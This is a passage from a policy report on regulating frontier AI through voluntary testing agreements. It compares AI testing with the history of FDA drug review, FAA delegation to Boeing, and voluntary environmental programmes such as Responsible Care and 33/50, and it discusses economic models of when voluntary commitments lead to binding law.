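Voluntary AI testing should be easier to organise than any of these schemes because it involves only about half a dozen leading American developers. Dunlop's assessors dealt with a whole industry, and five manufacturers misunderstood the procedure within about two years. NHTSA's order went to 108 companies. The embryo authority had to visit clinics and laboratories one by one. American gene research was spread over many universities, although most depended on a few federal funders.

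But a small number of large companies have more bargaining power, and a single refusal leaves more of the industry unchecked. Foreign developers also matter more. A British committee could rely on British doctors not to prescribe a drug it had not cleared, but neither CAISI nor AISI can do much about a Chinese model that anyone can download.

AI also changes much faster than medicines do. Counted from AISI's launch, the embryo authority's timetable would bring compulsory licensing of AI to Britain in 2030, and the Dunlop Committee's would bring it in 2031. Waiting that long was workable for drugs because an approved drug stays the same, so a sound review remains useful for years. A review of a frontier model is of little use in judging the model that replaces it a few months later, and even the tests become outdated.

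Recombinant DNA research moved at closer to AI's speed, but scientists stopped the riskiest work while they wrote the rules, which slowed the technology as well as postponing the law. Automated vehicles are a better comparison for a government that won't slow AI down. Their software changes often, but crash reports are as informative about each new version as about the last. Incident reporting should therefore stay useful longer than any particular test of what an AI model can do.

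AI compares worst with the other fields on secrecy. The Dunlop Committee was very discreet in public, but companies gave it all their data on a drug, and the embryo authority's members visited the laboratories they licensed. Government AI testers usually get much less information about a model and see little of how the company works.

The scientists who paused their experiments in 1974 could trust one another partly because a breach would have come out in a journal. Car crashes are also hard to hide, because they happen on public roads, usually in front of witnesses. But if an AI developer broke a promise about a model it used only in-house, outsiders might well never know. An AI agency that relied on reputation, as the biologists did, would need another way to detect breaches, such as on-site inspectors or legal protection for employees who report them.

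## How did older regulators build expertise after they gained legal powers?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both had the legal power to keep products off the market before they had enough experts to check every product. The FDA slowly built its expertise by borrowing scientists and later by charging drug companies for reviews. The FAA let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, and when Boeing designed the 737 MAX, the agency's engineers no longer knew enough about the work they had handed over. Postponing compulsory AI tests until a government can run them would reverse this order by putting expertise first.

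### From the 1906 law to the 1938 law

The FDA's drug centre began as a single official who assessed drug problems just before the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, according to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. The act mainly let officials police what companies claimed about their ingredients. A company needed no government approval to sell a new drug, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

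The FDA knew the law was weak and in 1933 recommended replacing it completely, but the bills met heavy resistance and stalled in Congress. In autumn 1937, a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a drug for infections, without testing it for safety. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous, and more than 100 people died, including 34 children.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The deaths made Congress act, but it could do so within a year because officials and legislators had been working on a bill since 1933. An agency that expects new powers only after a disaster therefore needs staff who know where the law is weak and have the changes ready. Outsiders can help with the drafting, but they rarely know which cases the agency could not pursue for lack of authority.

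### Default approval and thalidomide

Under the 1938 act, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes. This default approval suited an agency with few reviewers, because they could concentrate on the drugs that worried them. But an application that nobody had time to read properly had the same legal result as one that a reviewer had studied and found sound.

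The FDA could pause its review deadline by asking for more data. It also stretched its authority over safety to cover some ineffective drugs. In 1955 it refused an application for Hepasyn, a cancer drug, arguing that an ineffective drug for a serious disease was unsafe when useful treatments existed.

On September 12, 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative under the name Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined as one of a handful of medical officers. It was the second application she had reviewed. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be "a very easy one", she recalled in her autobiography, quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The drug was already in wide use in other countries.

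Kelsey reviewed the clinical trials while colleagues checked the chemistry and animal studies. The colleagues found discrepancies between the original German studies and the English translations, and hints that the body might not absorb the drug as the company described. Many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than science, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*. Kelsey sent the application back and asked for proof.

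She then learned that patients in Europe were reporting tingling in their arms and legs, a sign of nerve damage, and asked for more evidence of safety. FDA historian John Swann told WTOP that her requests reset the 60-day clock several times (*She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024). Merrell put intense pressure on her and her superiors, but she refused to approve the drug.

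If nobody had objected, Merrell could have started selling thalidomide in November 1960, about a year before the birth defects came to light. Kelsey noticed that the evidence was poor, and the law let her delay the drug for that reason. She hadn't predicted the birth defects, but a competent reviewer can recognize poor evidence without knowing what harm a product will cause.

Her refusal did not protect everyone, because Merrell had distributed Kevadon to nearly 20,000 American patients, including some pregnant women, without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide in the United States. The 1938 act controlled sales but gave officials little information about what companies did with a drug before approval. AI regulators could face a similar gap if a law covers a model's public release but developers have already been using the model in-house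 for months.

### The 1962 amendments

Thalidomide showed the weakness of default approval, which let a drug go on sale unless the FDA objected before a deadline. The United States avoided thousands of birth defects because a new FDA reviewer, under pressure, kept finding reasons to object as each deadline approached. A busier reviewer might have let a deadline pass. In October 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could go on sale. The law gave the agency 180 days to decide, or longer if the review required it.

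The FDA could now take longer to review a new drug without the delay letting an unsafe one onto the market. But delays did more harm to companies and to patients waiting for a good drug, because new drugs no longer went on sale automatically when the agency fell behind.

Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Thalidomide doesn't explain this requirement well, because it was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, initially because of high prices, and his hearings had uncovered other problems. His price controls dropped out of the bill, but the efficacy requirement stayed. Officials also needed evidence of efficacy to judge safety, since nearly every drug has side effects that must be weighed against its benefits.

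Several other changes affected how companies and the FDA learned about drugs. The agency would monitor clinical trials more closely, and patients in most trials had to give informed consent. Manufacturers had to keep records of harmful side effects and report them promptly. According to another FDA history, the agency increasingly took over testing standards that the American Medical Association and other private bodies had set on a voluntary basis. Some of the technical groundwork for a binding system therefore already existed when the FDA needed it.

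### Borrowed experts and the older drugs

The 1962 amendments required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked. About 4,000 of them were still on sale. The British committee on new drugs left the equivalent review to its successors, but Congress gave the FDA the whole backlog at once, and the agency didn't have enough experts to review it.

In 1966 the FDA's new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, according to the academy's *Drug Efficacy Study*. The academy organised 30 panels of six experts. Companies submitted their evidence, and the panels rated each use of a drug as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between. They finished in June 1969, after judging about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses.

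Doctors had prescribed the drugs for years, but only 12% were effective for everything their makers claimed, and the panels rated 40% of the uses as less than effective. A drug that failed to meet one claim could still work well for another condition.

The panels took about three years, but the FDA needed much longer to act on their findings. It had to analyse more data, design some trials itself, hold hearings and fight companies in court. By 1984 it had completed 98% of the programme and concluded that about a third of the drugs it approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. The FDA still had a few proceedings open in 2022, and its policy was to let the drugs involved stay on the market in the meantime. Some critics think the agency was too zealous and removed safe and useful drugs.

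About 180 outside experts could rate the evidence quickly because medicine already had many university scientists and doctors who knew how to read a trial. Government AI testers have fewer such people to call on. Even with a much bigger pool of experts, the FDA would still have needed its own scientists and lawyers to turn an expert opinion into a decision, defend that decision in a hearing and order a company to stop selling a drug.

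The FDA kept using outside panels after the backlog was cleared. *Fifty Years of Expert Advice* (Schwartz, 2016) traces the agency's regular use of them to this review. The panels advise the FDA, which makes the decision.

### What user fees bought

By the early 1990s the FDA had a large backlog of new applications, and Congress worried about patients waiting for treatments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The 180-day deadline in the 1962 law had evidently done little to constrain the agency, since the median standard drug approved in 1993 had taken 27 months.

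The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. In return, the agency accepted goals for how quickly it would finish them. Companies paid a fee when they submitted most applications, plus annual fees for their factories and for certain drugs already on sale.

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the fees let the FDA raise its review staff from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. The money helped speed up approvals. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs fell to 14 months. Times for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance over existing treatments, settled at about six months from 1997. But times for standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose again, from 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2001.

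The new reviewers also worked under more pressure. The 1997 renewal shortened some review times and added deadlines for meeting with companies and replying to their requests. GAO found that the workload had grown, and that this may have reduced training and led more reviewers to leave. Most scientific occupations in drug review lost staff faster than comparable jobs at other federal health agencies.

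Fees paid for 7% of drug reviews in 1993 and nearly half in 2001. The law required the FDA to keep spending at least as much of its appropriation on drug reviews as before, adjusted for inflation, so that Congress could not replace public money with fees. This protected drug reviews but left other work to absorb the shortfalls. Food and medical devices received a smaller share of the FDA's budget, partly because the agency had to find money for pay rises that Congress had not funded.

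Fees also give companies a regular chance to bargain with their regulator, because the programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. The current term ends in September 2027. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry representatives asked during renewal talks why the FDA was spending more fee money on payroll after cutting staff in 2025. The question is reasonable, since companies pay $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, but a regulator should not need its industry's approval to hire.

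An agency can let companies pay for reviewers, but it has to control what the reviewers look for and when they may refuse approval. It also needs enough public money to keep working if the fees stop. These protections would matter even more in AI, where an agency might depend on fees from half a dozen developers and would lose a noticeable share of its funding if one withdrew.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

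*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how the new deadlines changed the FDA's decisions. The FDA was originally expected to decide on standard drugs within 12 months and priority drugs within six. The deadline for standard drugs fell to ten months in 1997. The FDA had to meet these deadlines in nine out of ten cases or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers.

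The researchers studied 1,034 new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month goal, the rate at which pending priority drugs won approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak around the sixth month. Standard drugs showed a similar pattern, and their peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the goal changed.

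They then compared the post-approval records of 337 drugs from the user-fee period. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The researchers thought the problem might lie in the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label warnings and the plans for managing risks. If that is right, some of the drugs deserved approval but needed better instructions.

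Researchers who worked with the FDA disputed the result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious factors that could affect both timing and safety. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was no longer statistically significant. With Miller and another colleague, they also analysed 219 drugs from an internal FDA database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017). They found no association between the timing of a decision and later warnings or withdrawals. Drugs with priority review got more warnings, which suggests that the type of drug may matter more than the timing of the decision.

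Carpenter had faced a similar dispute over an earlier study. After the FDA pointed out errors, he admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, his corrected figures showed severe safety problems in 15% of drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the others, compared with 14% and 3% originally.

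Only 11 of the 219 drugs in the FDA database left the market for safety reasons, so a few corrections can change the result, and the sevenfold figure for withdrawals deserves little weight. The FDA researchers had better access to records, but they were also defending the agency's own decisions. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that another team studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and did find more safety problems among those approved close to a deadline.

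Officials also seem to hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in several countries approved far more drugs in December than in other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose before Lunar New Year. Patients later reported more harm from the drugs approved in these rushes, even among drugs for the same kinds of disease. But the researchers could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they left open whether the rush did more harm than good.

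Deadlines clearly bunch decisions together. They probably also cause reviewers to miss some safety problems that a longer review would have caught, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. A government can still use deadlines to keep reviews from dragging on, as long as the agency can say "not yet" without losing its budget. Reviewers need the authority to stop the clock when a company's evidence is poor, as Kelsey did, and someone other than the original reviewer should check decisions made at the last minute.

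### How the FAA came to rely on manufacturers

Federal officials began certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. As with drug regulation, a disaster led to wider powers, but the FAA got the expertise it needed in a different way.

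The manufacturer of a new airliner has to agree with the FAA on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the plane meets them, then run the tests and calculations. Someone must confirm for the government that the evidence is good enough. The 1958 act allowed the FAA to delegate this last step to private individuals, a practice that was already decades old. Some of them were the manufacturer's own engineers, who checked their employer's work for the FAA.

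The FAA did this because an airliner requires an enormous number of checks, and the people who designed a part often understand it best. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Outside experts had long warned that relying on company engineers could weaken the FAA's own knowledge. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, a National Academy of Sciences committee under George Low accepted the practice but found that the FAA's staff were falling behind the industry technically. *Aircraft Certification* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification work without having defined which critical tasks it should keep.

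Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed many of these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. In 2005 it adopted a rule that let it authorise a whole company instead, called Organization Designation Authorization. The company then chose and managed the employees who acted for the government. Boeing received this authority in 2009. The FAA no longer had to supervise each engineer, but company managers now stood between the agency and the people doing its checks.

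### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes, one by Lion Air in Indonesia in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. The first version worked only at high speed and moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser slightly. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, while still relying on one sensor at a time. The change made a sensor failure much more dangerous, but several FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

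In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported on the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had received information about MCAS piecemeal, in different documents. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had understood the whole system. It also found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists. That office had about 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the company's delegated authority.

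The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, described how little the FAA could rely on those employees to report safety problems. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

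A larger FAA office might not have caught everything, because it never received some of the information. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training MAX pilots would need. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

The FAA also didn't always use the expertise it had. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including one over how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive an engine breaking apart. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash happened about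 three months after the estimate.

### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act let the FAA keep delegating work to companies but returned to the agency some of the decisions it had lost track of. For large airliners, the FAA now has to approve each employee a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and it assigns its own specialists to advise them. A company faces fines if its managers pressure these employees.

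The act also addressed gaps in the information about MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and report significant changes to those systems. The FAA must examine the assumptions behind a new critical feature, including how quickly a pilot will react, before it may delegate checks on that feature.

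These rules suggest what an agency has to keep when private bodies do its testing, as some lawmakers propose for AI. The agency can hand over routine checks that have a known method and a clear pass mark. Its own engineers need to decide which parts are new or dangerous, and the company has to tell them when those parts change. The engineers also need to talk directly to the people doing the checks and have bosses who will back them against the company. To stay up to date, they need to do some of the technical work themselves, because people who only read others' reports gradually lose the ability to spot a bad one.

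The reform has only partly worked. A group of experts that the act required reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against employees doing FAA work, but that retaliation was still possible. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. This was a manufacturing failure, unrelated to the design checks that missed MCAS. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the FAA had again failed to make Boeing fix recurring problems.

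The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. It gave back part of that authority in September 2025. Boeing and the FAA now issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so government inspectors still regularly examine finished aircraft themselves.

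## When does a voluntary scheme lead to binding law, and when does it prevent it?

The FDA and the FAA already had legal powers while they built their expertise. A government that starts with voluntary AI testing has to obtain those powers later, and by then the scheme may have made a law easier to pass or made it look unnecessary. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1990s. Most of the evidence comes from pollution control, where researchers can check companies' promises against measured emissions.

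### The stepping-stone and pre-emption arguments

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford describes voluntary commitments as an early stage of law-making. In his account, companies write their own safety policies, and governments then combine these into broad joint commitments. Practices that prove workable become the industry norm, and legislators can make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. His example is aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later formed the basis of federal rules.

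The main benefit of a voluntary scheme is that legislators can see a rule working before they impose it. Wildeford contrasts this with America's National Environmental Policy Act, under which full environmental reviews can take more than four or five years and hold up clean energy projects. A voluntary practice can also gain some legal force without a statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a developer that skips a common safety test may be easier to sue.

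According to the pre-emption argument, companies volunteer just enough to make a law seem unnecessary, and they set the standard themselves. Climate policy offers some support for this. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. But those governments already feared harming production and jobs, so some of the taxes might have failed anyway.

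Wildeford accepts much of the case against relying on pledges. He notes, for instance, that Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and that a developer that takes safety seriously may fall behind one that doesn't. He concludes that voluntary commitments probably need to become binding, and worries that AI is moving too fast for this to happen in the usual way. A commenter on the essay thought he was still too generous to pledges, which could be "actually counter-productive" if they lulled people into a false sense of safety. Legislators have limited time and are unlikely to spend it on a problem they think companies are handling.

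### What a company will accept to avoid a law

The standard model of this bargain comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. An agency offers a polluting company an agreement. If the company refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a law. In the simplified form that students learn, as in SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, the company accepts if

V ≤ p × M

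where V is the cost of the voluntary agreement to the company, p is the chance of a law if it refuses, and M is what the law would cost it.

Suppose a law requiring testing would cost an AI developer $40 million a year, and the developer sees a 50% chance that it passes. The developer will accept a voluntary agreement that costs up to $20 million a year. That limit falls to $4 million if the chance of a law is 10%, and rises to $36 million if it is 90%.

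The public may get more for that money than the figures imply, because a company can often meet a voluntary target more cheaply than a detailed legal one. Suppose the law would require 20 tests at $2 million each, but the developer could arrange equally good tests voluntarily for $1 million each. If the chance of a law were 50%, the developer would agree to up to 20 tests, as many as the law would require. If the chance were 10%, it would agree to at most four.

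The agency also settles for less when a law is unlikely, because the alternative to a weak agreement is probably nothing. How strong the agreement is depends on which side bargains better. A companion paper, Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, concludes that a greater chance of a law generally leads to a stronger agreement. If the chance is high enough, the agreement can be as strong as the public would ideally want, but this isn't guaranteed.

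The model fits the timing of CAISI's three new agreements in May 2026, which came a day after the reports about compulsory clearance. But the companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the reports can't be the whole explanation.

Companies may also volunteer to gain public goodwill, receive subsidies or avoid the cost of an accident, as Segerson (1998) explains in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*. With no subsidy and no threat of a law, a food company will take precautions only if the extra sales and goodwill, plus the expected savings on accidents, exceed the cost. Free expert testing is a similar incentive for AI developers. But the market rewards safety only if customers can judge the risk, which they can rarely do with a frontier model.

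When several companies face the threat of a law, each would like the others to bear the cost of preventing it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when the threat applies to the whole industry, some companies would still have a reason to take part while the rest benefited without joining. A government that judges a scheme by the number of companies that sign could therefore leave out the developers it most needs to test.

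The bargain is also a problem for the stepping-stone argument. The company pays V because the agreement replaces the law. If the government treats the agreement as preparation for a law, the company is paying for something it won't get. Let q be the chance of a law even if the company signs. The company will then pay at most (p − q) × M. For the developer facing even odds of a $40 million law, a 30% chance of a law after signing cuts the limit from $20 million to $8 million. If signing doesn't change the chance of a law, the limit is zero.

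A government that openly plans to legislate therefore needs to offer companies something else. It could give prior testing some credit towards a future licence, much as Britain did for embryo researchers. Companies may also want to influence how officials write the law.

### When companies act first

Companies can also act before an agency offers a bargain. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), modelled companies that clean up early so that nobody campaigns for a law. Campaigners have to spend time and money on organising and lobbying, and if companies reduce the harm enough, the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies the effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies facing a greater threat of such a campaign, measured by membership of conservation groups, released fewer toxic chemicals.

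This kind of pre-emption can be good for the public. Campaigners hold off only if the voluntary improvement leaves them at least as well off as an expensive campaign with an uncertain result, and both sides avoid the expense of a political fight. But the harder it is for the public to organise, the less companies have to do to pre-empt a campaign. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack or a new pathogen are scattered and can't identify themselves in advance, so AI developers might need to make only small improvements.

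The results also depend on early action being hard to undo. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) treats it as an irreversible investment. That is reasonable for a chimney filter, but an AI company can quickly rewrite its safety policy after campaigners have moved on to other issues.

They also argue that a stronger threat of legislation doesn't always produce more voluntary action, contrary to the common view. The table applies their model to an industry where campaigning for a law would cost the industry's opponents 4% of what they would gain from it. The industry's costs rise with the square of how much it improves, so the last improvements are the most expensive.

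| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Voluntary action needed to prevent the campaign, as a share of what the law would require | Cost of that action, as a share of the law's cost | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4% | Acts early |
| 50% | 92% | 85% | Does nothing and takes its chances |
| 95% | 96% | 92% | Acts early |

When a law is unlikely, the industry can discourage campaigners with a small voluntary step. When a law is almost certain, the industry would bear nearly its full cost anyway, so it may as well act voluntarily and avoid the campaign. At even odds, preventing the campaign would cost 85% of what the law would, while waiting costs 50% on average, so the industry waits. If campaigning were more expensive, the range of odds at which the industry waits would shrink or vanish. A government that hints at a law without making it likely may get neither a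 law nor much voluntary action.

Companies can also weaken the threat of a law by making improvements before negotiations begin. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models an agency that has to work to get a law passed, for example by gathering evidence for legislators. In their model, if companies have already made some improvements, the agency has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into it. The companies can then negotiate a softer agreement, which leaves the public worse off than if the companies had done nothing before the talks. However, if the agency can only seek a law, early action benefits the public because the improvements remain even if the law fails.

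AI has followed roughly the order that is damaging in these models. Companies such as Anthropic first published their own safety policies, and governments then negotiated voluntary commitments and testing agreements. But the result depends on the models' assumptions. Fleckinger and Glachant note that when Lyon and Maxwell had the agency try for legislation before offering an agreement, early action by companies helped the public. These models are most useful for identifying what a government should avoid, such as letting an agency stop preparing legislation because companies have published good policies.

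### Threats between a polite request and a shutdown

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, proposed a way for regulators to combine cooperation with threats. It pictured sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the wide base by persuading companies, which is cheap and often works. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks fines, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the company improves.

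In an enforcement pyramid, the severe penalties at the top are supposed to make persuasion work at the bottom. The steps in between matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this. In 2026 the American government had voluntary agreements at the bottom and the export controls that took Claude Fable and Mythos offline at the top, with very little in between. Under the testing agreements, it could not fine Anthropic or give the company a month to fix a safeguard. AISI has only voluntary agreements. The EU AI Office comes closest to a full pyramid because its powers include intermediate steps such as fines.

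Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself, then supervises that self-regulation, and imposes direct rules if that fails. The approach requires officials to notice failure. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the information that regulators see, so that a regulator could not quietly overlook a company's failings. AI testing agreements don't provide for this access, and their results mostly stay between developers and governments.

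In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's paper and plastics industries and found that the prospect of legislation was important in getting companies to regulate themselves. Two industries are too few to show how often the threat of legislation succeeds, and a scheme that starts because of a threat may still achieve little.

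*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two AI developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves faster and saves money, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping safety work doubles a developer's speed, both are drawn towards skipping it when the risk of disaster is between 50% and about 83%, even though both would do better if both were careful. In the model, punishing every unsafe developer could stifle useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Letting developers choose whether to promise safety, and punishing only those that break their promise, avoids this problem.

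The proposal depends on someone detecting broken promises. Developers can choose whether to sign, but the commitments bind them once they do. In the model, a disaster also counts as a loss to the developer that caused it. If an AI accident mainly harmed outsiders, letting developers decline to make a promise would look much less attractive.

### Responsible Care

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, set up Responsible Care, one of the most closely studied voluntary schemes. All the association's members had to adopt it. The association was responding to the public, which blamed the whole industry for a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

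The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how far they should cut pollution. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

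King and Lenox used data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of a mild solvent. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. They then estimated which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members. In some versions of the analysis, they compared each company with itself over time to account for lasting differences between companies that were missing from the data.

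Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join the programme, and so were those that polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. This result is more damaging for the programme because dirtier companies usually have the easiest improvements still to make. But the codes covered more than emissions, and the programme may have improved emergency planning without affecting emissions.

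The scheme may even have protected poor performers. King and Lenox suggest that a shared badge can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. As Wildeford points out, a common standard helps people sue a company for negligence if it ignores the standard. But a weak standard also helps companies that follow it defend themselves, because they can point to their membership in the scheme as proof that they followed accepted practice.

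Responsible Care later became stricter. Responding to the research, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He argues that effective schemes have impartial checks and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

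King and Lenox could expose the programme's weakness only because a separate law required factories to report their toxic emissions every year. If they had relied on the companies' self-assessments, they would have seen members reporting progress. AI has no equivalent public record of what every developer's models can do or how often they cause accidents.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA publicly recognised companies that joined and did not penalise those that stayed out. Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule, and the programme became a popular example of voluntary regulation.

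Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied American chemical companies between 1991 and 1993. They found that joining the EPA's 33/50 programme led to a significant fall in toxic releases, after allowing for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They also concluded that companies joined partly to avoid future liabilities and the cost of compulsory rules. Xepapadeas (2004) cites their work in calling 33/50 a success achieved under a background threat of legislation. Innes and Sam (2008) also concluded that the programme reduced pollution, but found that inspectors visited participants less often afterwards, although the EPA had promised that joining would be "enforcement neutral".

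Other researchers thought the programme had claimed credit for cuts that companies would have made anyway. The 1988 baseline predated the programme by more than two years, so reductions made before it began counted towards its target. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) pointed out that two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and that companies had to phase them out by law. When she excluded them, she found no reduction among participants in the chemical industry. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) concluded that the fall in releases mostly reflected a trend independent of the programme. In a 2011 paper, they asked whether such a programme might simply be a way to capitalise on cuts that companies already expected to make.

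The sceptics seem to have the better case on the headline figure, because a voluntary programme deserves no credit for removing chemicals that the law was already banning. It is harder to tell whether the programme had a small effect of its own. Resources (2007), a magazine article reviewing voluntary programmes, notes that supporters and opponents sometimes draw opposite conclusions about the same programme. Reviewers could identify gains of around 5% at most. Gains of that size are worth having if the programme costs little, but they are a poor substitute for a law meant to prevent serious harm.

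### What makes companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA and committed to regular self-checks. The researchers examined which facilities then improved their compliance and how closely regulators had been watching them.

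Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else*, a summary of the research, that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than "their shaking fists".

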